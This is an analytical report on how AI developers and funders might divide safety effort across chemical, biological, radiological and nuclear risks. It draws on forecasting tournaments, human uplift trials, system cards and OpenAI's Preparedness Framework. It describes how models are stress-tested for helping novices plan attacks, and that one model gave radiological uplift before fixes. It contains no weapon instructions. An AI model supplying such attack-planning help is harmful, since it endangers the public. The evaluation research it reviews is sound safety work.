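The biological figures come from Williams and the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute. For events causing 1,000 deaths, superforecasters were much more worried about biology. They expected two biological attacks by 2050, while their 4% chance of nuclear use by 2030 implies roughly 13% by 2050 if the yearly risk stays the same. But for catastrophes killing 10% of humanity, they thought a nuclear one was five times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen. The experts' ranking changes again for extinction, but each group of experts was judging its own field, so this may reflect how pessimistic the two professions are.

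The tournament had no questions on dirty bombs because FRI's experts didn't think such bombs could plausibly cause a catastrophe. That omission is reasonable for a study of threats to humanity, but a city government worried about the cost of evacuating its centre would need different forecasts.

The nuclear figures are mainly about war between states that already have the weapons. Many forecasters thought that killing 10% of humanity would take many warheads or a severe nuclear winter, and some ruled out terrorists for that reason. FRI also asked who would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030. The median superforecaster put the probability at 1% for Russia and 0.02% for non-state actors. The 4% figure is therefore not a good justification for an AI company to test whether its chatbot helps terrorists build a bomb.

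Forecasts with different end dates and death thresholds are also easy to compare wrongly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. If P is the chance over n years and the risk is constant, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Over the 21 years from 2024, the experts' figure becomes 0.24% a year. This is close to the 0.3% a year that experts in another FRI study gave for a human-caused epidemic, but the threshold for that epidemic was only 100,000 deaths, a hundredth of the nuclear threshold.

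### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

That 0.3% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

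Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. Righetti estimated that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000.

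Later evidence lowered the estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after a laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters only roughly doubled their estimate when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, evidently because they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

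Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so part of the 0.3% is the risk of accidents rather than attacks. The survey doesn't report how large that part is, so an organisation that wants to estimate the risk of attacks would have to estimate the accident share separately and subtract it.

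Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2050 or 2100. On 38 shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned chances of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores AI models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while experts had assigned 21%, 25% and 44%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This is a reason to give old forecasts of AI-related risk less weight, particularly the low ones from superforecasters.

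### Likely attacks or extreme ones

Some analysts would put most effort into the rare attacks that could kill millions. Others, including Arnold and Mauroni, think such scenarios already get too much attention. Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier.

If attacks ten times as deadly are exactly ten times as rare, large and small attacks contribute equally to expected deaths. If they are only five times as rare, large attacks account for most of the expected deaths, and if they are fifty times as rare, small attacks do.

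The superforecasters' figures for biology favour focusing on extreme attacks. They expected one non-state attack with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 and 0.038 with at least 100,000. An attack at the higher threshold would kill 100 times as many people as one at the lower, but they expected it to be only about 26 times as rare. The experts expected two of the smaller attacks and none of the larger, which favours focusing on smaller attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, or may not have connected the two estimates.

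Chemical attacks probably become much rarer as they become deadlier, because killing more people takes more of the chemical. Binder and Ackerman write in *CBRN Terrorism* (2023) that most recorded incidents wouldn't count as uses of weapons of mass destruction, and that weapons in general usually become harder to acquire or produce as their intended effects grow. Contagious pathogens are the exception, because they multiply after release.

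Sceptics also point to a history of failed predictions. After the Aum attacks, several public figures predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack by terrorists within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack over the next five years at 50%. Insurgents carried out chemical attacks in Iraq in 2007, but not on the scale that people feared, so whether the experts were right depends on how severe an attack must be to count.

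The absence of a deliberate pandemic since 1990 doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or serious. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in 35 years. Some forecasters in the tournament used the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 35 years, that rules out only chances above about 9% a year.

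The benefit of a safeguard also depends on what attackers do after they abandon a plot. In 12 of the 32 abandoned CBRN plots that Binder found, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A safeguard that stops a small chemical attack may therefore save few lives if the attacker uses a bomb instead. A small group could not do as much harm with ordinary explosives as a pandemic would, so preventing a pandemic avoids nearly all of the harm even if the attacker switches to explosives.

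The sceptics have a good case on chemical attacks, where past attacks provide considerable evidence about the likely harm and the quantity of agent limits extreme outcomes. The range of possible harm should still include an attack on the scale of Halabja. The sceptics' case is much weaker on contagious pathogens, where extreme outcomes deserve heavy weight despite the poor evidence, as long as the estimate includes the many ways an attack could fail.

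### Knowledge or material

AI mainly supplies knowledge, while existing controls mostly restrict access to material. How much AI matters in a domain therefore depends on whether attackers are limited mainly by knowledge or by material.

**Nuclear.** Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Producing it takes large, expensive facilities, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal or buy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian material in nearly every country without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check governments' records of the material, take samples and use cameras and seals to detect any diversion to weapons. These checks are called safeguards, but they don't physically protect the material from thieves, which is each government's responsibility.

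For non-state groups, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the nuclear material. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament thought terrorists couldn't plausibly get a nuclear weapon, or the ability to use one, without a state's help.

**Radiological.** Hospitals, factories and laboratories worldwide use strong radioactive sources. In a code of conduct that isn't legally binding, the IAEA asks governments to license these sources, keep registers and guard the most dangerous ones, but security varies from country to country. As with nuclear weapons, the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the material, though this obstacle is much weaker for radioactive sources. An attacker would also have less to learn from AI. Locking up sources, registering them and replacing dangerous ones with safer equipment would probably reduce the risk more than restricting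 chatbots' answers about radiation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Its inspectors also visit industrial sites that handle listed chemicals. These controls make military agents hard to get, but no treaty could remove the ordinary chemicals that factories use in huge quantities.

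The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reports that at least 90 of roughly 200 chemical attacks by terrorists involved toxic industrial chemicals or materials. These chemicals were generally less lethal than nerve agents. Most people who set out to make a chemical weapon managed to produce something. This suggests that knowledge and materials are not much of an obstacle to small attacks, which are limited mainly by how few people want to carry them out.

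Larger attacks need both more chemicals and more skill. Binder found that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. AI could therefore matter most for someone who can already get chemicals and wants to do much more harm with them. Controls on large purchases of the relevant chemicals would still help, because an attacker with better advice would need large amounts of them.

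**Biological.** The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Negotiations on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Export controls and national laboratory rules provide some control, but many pathogens exist in nature, and most of the equipment has ordinary uses.

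Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason for it. Many do this voluntarily. The rules behind it are patchy:

- In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with government funding to buy only from companies that screen. It didn't bind companies selling to anyone else. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
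- Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024.
- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

Requiring DNA companies by law to screen orders and customers could greatly reduce the risk of an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts estimated a 1.25% yearly risk of a large epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered the estimate to 0.4% if the law also required this screening and AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks. The study's scenario assumed that the most advanced models' weights stayed private, so the estimate doesn't show how well screening would work if anyone could download them.

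Lack of knowledge comes closer to being the main obstacle in biology than in the other three domains. That knowledge includes practical skill, which is harder to pass on in writing. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience, and concludes that bioweapons are difficult to make and that AI may not soon change this much. However, *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warns that automated laboratories and "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. Good instructions would then be more dangerous, because people could use them with less practical skill.

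### Whether states break the argument

Controls on nuclear material are a good reason to think AI matters little for a terrorist group that wants a nuclear weapon. They are a much weaker reason to think so for states, because a government can mine uranium, build an enrichment plant or divert material from a civilian programme. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the median superforecaster in the tournament expected ten by 2030 and eleven by 2050.

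Once a state has the material, its remaining problems are engineering, time and secrecy. Libya shows how hard these can be. It bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but was still far from having a bomb when it gave up the project in 2003. It had too few experienced people. An AI model that could provide some of the missing expertise would have been more useful to Libya than to a terrorist group without uranium.

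Countries with large nuclear establishments are a less serious AI concern because they have their own specialists and classified records, and several built their first weapons before personal computers existed. AI would probably help most in a country with money, some access to nuclear material and few experienced weapons engineers. Few countries fit this description, and intelligence agencies watch them closely, but one new nuclear power could affect the risk of war for decades.

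The argument was always weaker for chemical and biological weapons, since states can get the materials for both. OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Superforecasters expected that seven countries would be believed to have biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the experts expected 10.5. States have laboratories and trained scientists, so beginner-level help from AI adds little. Many forecasters thought that states had little reason to use weapons that are so hard to aim, though some expected technology to weaken that restraint.

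Controls on nuclear material can also fail. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. A company that spends little time testing for nuclear risk because the material is controlled should revisit that decision after an event like this, even if its models haven't changed.

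## Measuring what AI adds in each domain

Uplift is the only one of the four inputs that researchers have to measure by experiment. The cheapest experiment is a benchmark, which tests what the model knows. Uplift also depends on whether people ask the model good questions, notice its wrong answers, and could have found the same help with a search engine. Researchers have to watch people use the model to find that out.

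### How an uplift study works

An uplift study works much like a drug trial. Researchers give some participants an AI model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The participants without the model serve as a control group, because otherwise a high score might only mean that the task was easy.

Study participants should resemble the attackers in the threat model. Most studies use novices, because safety frameworks usually focus on whether AI makes people dangerous who weren't before. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) limited how much participants could already know. Chemistry participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, and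 that experts could already plan an attack without it. The point about experts is doubtful, since a trained team may still lack a particular skill.

Most studies use ordinary internet search with AI features switched off as the baseline, but the choice of baseline can decide the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the model Beam with a similar open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and reports no gain in biology. That is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, because an attacker could use the other model anyway. But if both models help a novice a great deal, this comparison wouldn't show it.

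*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how much the baseline matters. The researchers tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, and AI helped on seven. On the eighth, participants with AI averaged 0.534 and those without it 0.582. The researchers had given everyone working on that set the published paper behind the problem, which probably removed the hardest part of the work. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so these scores are less reliable than the others.

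Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which participants had access to the model. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Written work is harder to disguise. Gupta and colleagues removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from participants' plans, but style can also reveal the use of AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and were more often step-by-step lists. An expert who guesses which plans had AI help may score them differently.

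Researchers also need to decide in advance what will count as uplift. Suppose a model makes no difference, and a study compares the groups on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A researcher who chose the measure afterwards could usually find some "uplift" to report. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures, so each has to pass a test at the 0.25% level. This makes false alarms rare but small real effects easy to miss.

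Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before the trial. They later lowered one pass mark, but did so before learning which samples came from which group, so they couldn't have picked the new mark to favour either group.

Researchers can't let participants carry out an attack, so they have to use a substitute. They can ask for a written plan and have experts judge whether it would work. A plan can cover an attack from start to finish, but the score is only the experts' opinion. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. These show whether participants actually succeed, but they cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. A model that improves people's plans may do little for their laboratory work, so neither kind of study can replace the other.

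### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, a risk consultancy, published the first large study to compare all four domains in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with about 530 (the paper says 527, but its group sizes add up to 531). Each participant worked on one domain, in a scenario that the researchers had written. The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

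- The control group wrote a plan in one session using internet search.
- The AI group wrote a plan in one session using the model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan using internet search, then came back for a second session to revise it with the model.

This gave two measures of uplift. For new plans, the researchers compared the AI group's plans with all the plans people had written without the model, including the crossover group's first versions. For revised plans, they compared the crossover group's second versions with its first. A model might be good at improving an existing plan but bad at starting one, or the reverse.

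At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts had advanced training or long experience in the domain, and the operational experts knew about terrorism, organised crime or security work. They scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, and brought in another expert when their scores were far apart.

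To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale (one point on the 11-point scales, or ten percentage points on an estimated probability). Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans, on at least one measure.

| Result | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 137 | 139 | 120 | 135 |
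| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of AI-assisted plans at expert level or above | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance that an AI-assisted plan delivers the weapon (for nuclear, the material) | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Historical rate used as the bar for that estimate | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, and it was mainly technical. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans and came close to the threshold, but it gave no technical uplift. Gupta and colleagues were least worried about biology.

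Chemistry had the highest share of expert-level ratings but no material uplift. The model evidently explained chemistry well, but people with a search engine wrote plans of similar technical quality to those written with the model. A company that measured only the quality of the model's explanations would have rated chemistry and radiology about equal, at 69% and 68%, and missed the difference in uplift between them.

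The last two rows of the table come from a check on whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. The researchers took the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates and compared it with a bar based on how often past attempts had succeeded. For the chemical, biological and radiological bars, they used the POICN database of incidents. The radiological bar was very low because only three of the 42 radiological plots in the database led to actual use. The radiological estimate of 23% passed it easily but would have failed the chemical or the biological bar, while the chemical estimate of 11% would have passed the radiological one. This check also has no control group, so it can't show whether plans written without AI would have passed too.

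Another supporting measure was even weaker. It counted a conversation as scientific instruction if any one of the model's responses contained both an instructional word such as "steps" and a technical word such as "gram", a test that a bread recipe could pass. In every domain, between 96% and 98% of plans met this standard, so it can't help anyone choose between domains.

Before the wider release, Amazon updated its content filters and trained the model not to give the kinds of radiological help the study had found. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

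### How much weight the results can bear

The radiological finding deserves some caution because the paper reports it inconsistently. The rule required gains in both new and revised plans. The text describes the radiological gain mainly in new plans, but a summary table lists the result as "slightly above" the threshold. Technical experts gave new radiological plans written with AI a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for revised ones. People who revised a plan may have kept the weaker structure of their first attempt.

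The comparison of new plans is more trustworthy than the comparison of revised plans. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement in the crossover group could have come from AI or from the four extra hours it had. This casts doubt on the near miss in chemistry, which came from revised plans, but not on the radiological gain, which came mostly from new plans.

Even a real gain in plan quality might not make an attack more likely. The experts scored each stage as though all the earlier stages had succeeded, so a model could show uplift by improving a late stage even if nearly every attacker would fail to get the material first. For radiological weapons, getting the material is the main obstacle. Better advice on obtaining a source would ease that obstacle, but better advice on what to do with one would help only the few people who already had it.

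The nuclear exercise covered acquiring nuclear material and moving it across a border, not designing a weapon. It found no uplift for beginners at smuggling, but it did not test whether a model could help a state's engineers with a weapon, which is where AI would probably matter most. An organisation would therefore be misusing the study if it cited it as evidence that AI adds little to nuclear weapons design.

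The study is also poor evidence for ranking the domains against each other, because the participants, the scenarios and most of the technical experts changed between domains. Biologists may mark more strictly than chemists, for example, which would explain some of the gap between 19% and 69%. Comparing people with and without AI in the same domain is fair, because the groups faced the same scenario and the same panel of experts.

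The study has other, familiar limits. Participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. They were novices with six hours to write, while a real attacker could take months and use ordinary searches to find much of what a model supplies in an afternoon. More time could also favour AI, if people learned to use it better. The researchers tested one model, which they did not name, and another could produce a different pattern. With about 45 people in most groups and a strict correction for multiple measures, the study could also have missed modest gains in any domain.

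Radiological risk still needs its own test. A company following METR's template, which leaves out radiological weapons, would not have run the test that found the problem. The finding took few resources to act on, but it does not justify moving large amounts of money into radiological work, because the plans came from beginners and existing controls cover the radioactive sources, which a chatbot can't supply.

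### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

Biology has by far the most evidence from human trials. The results vary widely, depending largely on what the participants had to do.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The headline result is that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times.

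Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had tried. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most sets, the best model working alone beat the novices with AI. The novices weren't using the models to their full ability, so the same models could provide more uplift as users become more skilled.

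In a study by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available supplies, but no teacher or written procedures. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

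Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on partial progress. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may also have made success less likely.

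The range is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference to completing the whole sequence. The trial is decent evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase.

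The records also show why AI helped so little. When participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and supplies, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

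The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both recruited beginners. Newer technology therefore can't explain why one found large uplift and the other found little. The difference is most likely due to the tasks they tested. The models were very good at answering questions about biology, but most beginners still failed in the laboratory because they lacked physical skill and couldn't spot bad advice. A good benchmark score can exaggerate how much danger a model adds.

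Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one continuous process, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But a real attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, hire help or use automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why low biological uplift doesn't settle priority

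There are several reasons not to conclude from the Amazon results that AI safety money should move from biology to radiological risk.

The rule for material uplift requires a gain of at least ten percentage points, which makes gains hard to detect in a domain where success is rare. If AI raised the chance that beginners' plans would work from 4% to 10%, the chance would be two and a half times as high, but the gain of six points would not meet the rule. A rise from 40% to 50% in another domain would meet it, though the chance would be only a quarter higher. In the Amazon study, technical experts gave biological plans written with AI a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so even a rise from zero would not have counted on that measure. Biology could still have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy, but it did not.

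Anthropic measured uplift as a ratio and found more than Amazon did. In its 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Opus 4 improved scores 2.53-fold and Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold, according to Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier work. These ratios are rough because the groups were so small. The difference from Amazon's result might come from the extra time, the scoring, or a stronger model, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

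The attack plans in the Amazon study also had a minimum severity of only 100 casualties. Even a perfect measurement at that scale would be little help in estimating pandemic risk, which is the main reason for giving biology priority.

Uplift also has to be multiplied by the harm a successful attack would cause. Suppose AI raises the chance that an attempted radiological attack succeeds from 10% to 20%, and a successful attack kills 20 people. AI then adds two expected deaths per attempt. Suppose it also raises the chance that an attempt to start a pandemic succeeds from 0.1% to 0.11%, and a successful one kills a million people. AI then adds 100 expected deaths per attempt, even though the increase in the success rate is far too small for any trial to detect. These numbers are invented, and radiological attempts might be more common, but the example shows that the domain where uplift is hardest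 to measure can still deserve the most effort.

If an undetectable increase is enough to justify spending, no trial result could ever lower biology's priority, and the decision depends entirely on forecasts of severity. But trials should be able to lower that priority somewhat. If several large laboratory trials with current models had found no benefit, even on partial progress, it would be reasonable to believe that AI had added little for beginners and to spend more on other sources of pandemic risk. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't justify that conclusion, because it found some benefit on partial progress and used models that are now old.

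### What the newest system cards report

Companies publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The evidence in them is much more detailed for biology than for any other domain.

Anthropic ran another human trial on virology for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. For chemistry, two experts with a background in chemical weapons defence probed the model. This kind of test can reveal dangerous answers, but with only two experts and no control group, it can't measure how much the model helps a beginner.

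Anthropic has since concluded that its best models could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It now concentrates on whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which is a higher threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short, with some uncertainty.

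MCNAIR notes in its outside review of the September decision that the assessment therefore focused on whether the model could replace or speed up expert researchers. Amazon's study excluded experts by design. Because one company is asking whether AI helps experts and the other whether it helps beginners, "no material uplift in biology" and "could significantly help well-resourced attackers" can both be true.

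These thresholds group chemical and biological weapons together, and neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro likewise treats CBRN as a group when describing its threat modelling.

A developer's decision to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold is also weaker evidence of uplift than a trial. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic took a similar step with Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out such help. Both precautions were reasonable, but a funder would be wrong to count either as a finding of uplift.

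Other developers rely on benchmarks for chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* pairs its human trial in biology with a multiple-choice test in chemistry, and acknowledges that a high score doesn't by itself show the ability to make a weapon. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon used the same family of tests, with 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. It also used human studies and a set of chemical images.

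The chemistry test has been too easy for some time, so it can't show which models are more dangerous. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every model beat the human experts' score of 43.3%, and the top three scored between 77% and 79%. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers help anyone, because a person with a search engine might find most of them too.

### Which trials are missing

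Human trials used to be rare even in biology. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting such a trial. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies by companies and outside researchers. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, and the tenth, by Anthropic in 2024, covered a mix of domains.

| Domain | Evidence from plans or computer tasks | Evidence from laboratory work |
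|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift | None among the listed studies |
| Biological | Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift. Zhang and colleagues: large uplift | Hong and colleagues: no significant uplift, some partial progress |
| Radiological | Gupta and colleagues: material uplift before the developer's fixes | None among the listed studies |
| Nuclear | Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift in moving material | None among the listed studies |

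The most useful new trial would be in chemistry, because lack of skill is one of the obstacles to larger chemical attacks. Researchers could set harmless tasks that need the same practical skills, as Hong and colleagues did in biology. The trial should include people with some training, who are most likely to benefit.

Laboratory trials would be less useful for radiological weapons, where the obstacle is getting the material. A second study of written plans, using another model and reporting each stage separately, would show whether the Amazon finding holds and whether it involves the stage that stops attackers. For nuclear weapons design, an open trial is probably impossible because the answers are secret, and only a government could run a closed one.

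### How quickly results age

Human trials are slow compared with the release of new models. In a study published in 2024, RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant uplift in planning biological attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic alone announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

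Findings of no uplift go out of date fastest, because later models are usually more capable and people get better at using them. Wrong DNA sequences held back Hong and colleagues' participants, and newer models make that sort of error less often. A finding of uplift from a model without safeguards lasts longer, but the developer can make it obsolete for the public version, as Amazon did. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model, one available to everyone with strong biology safeguards and one for approved organisations. A result is incomplete unless the researchers say which product they tested.

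Anyone using these results to divide effort should therefore record the model and date beside each estimate of uplift, and widen the range as the model ages. As of December 2026, the models tested in the laboratory trial are about a year and a half old. The trial's estimate of 1.4-fold uplift is still the best starting point for judging how much AI helps beginners with hands-on work, but planners should now give more weight to the top of its range than to the bottom. Repeating the trial on a small scale with a current model could be more informative than another large analysis of the old data, especially if the researchers used the same tasks and scoring.

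## How AI developers divide testing and safeguards

For each domain, a developer decides whether to set a capability threshold, whether to test for it, which safeguards to apply, and how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse. These decisions don't always match. A developer can block questions about nuclear weapons without testing how well its model can answer them, or test chemistry every month without saying what score would change its plans.

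### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, includes an unusually explicit procedure for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" only if the risk is:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for frontier AI to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
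- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost using existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

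Whenever OpenAI releases a model that its framework covers, it tests the model for risks in the tracked categories and ties safeguards to the results. A risk that doesn't meet all the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm can become a "research category". OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these risks, but sets no threshold that would hold back a release.

The framework doesn't show how each domain scored. Judging from the evidence on harm, controls and uplift, the results would look roughly like this:

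| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can get a source | Mainly for states |
| Measurable | Partly, with many tests but few in a laboratory | Partly, with few tests of practical skill | Partly, through written plans | Barely, outside government |
| Severe | Yes, possibly millions of deaths | Yes, but only in a very large attack | Probably not by deaths, conceivably by cost | Yes |
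| Net new | Probably, for beginners | Probably, for beginners attempting a large attack | Doubtful, since material is the main obstacle | Doubtful for terrorists, possible for a state short of engineers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, because an outbreak can be hard to stop | Yes | Partly, since cleaning up is possible but slow | Yes |

Biology passes most easily. Chemistry passes too, though only because of rare attacks on the scale of Halabja.

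Nuclear weapons obviously meet the severity criterion, so OpenAI most likely left them out because the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI describes research categories as risks that either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or cause no direct harm themselves, and the second description can't apply to a nuclear weapon. OpenAI also says it would respond to a nuclear or radiological capability by consulting the US government and strengthening safeguards, allowing for the difficulty of handling classified information.

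Difficulty of measurement alone is a weak reason to leave radiological risk untracked, because Amazon has measured radiological uplift in written plans. Radiological weapons are more likely to fall below the severity threshold, because a dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer than thousands of people. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risk in one research category, although a better nuclear test would be a reason to track only nuclear risk, and a lower severity threshold would mostly affect radiological risk.

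One critic, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disliked much of the new version but accepted this change, arguing that biology was by far the biggest of the four threats. That is a good reason to spend most of the money on biology, but it doesn't justify spending nothing on the other three.

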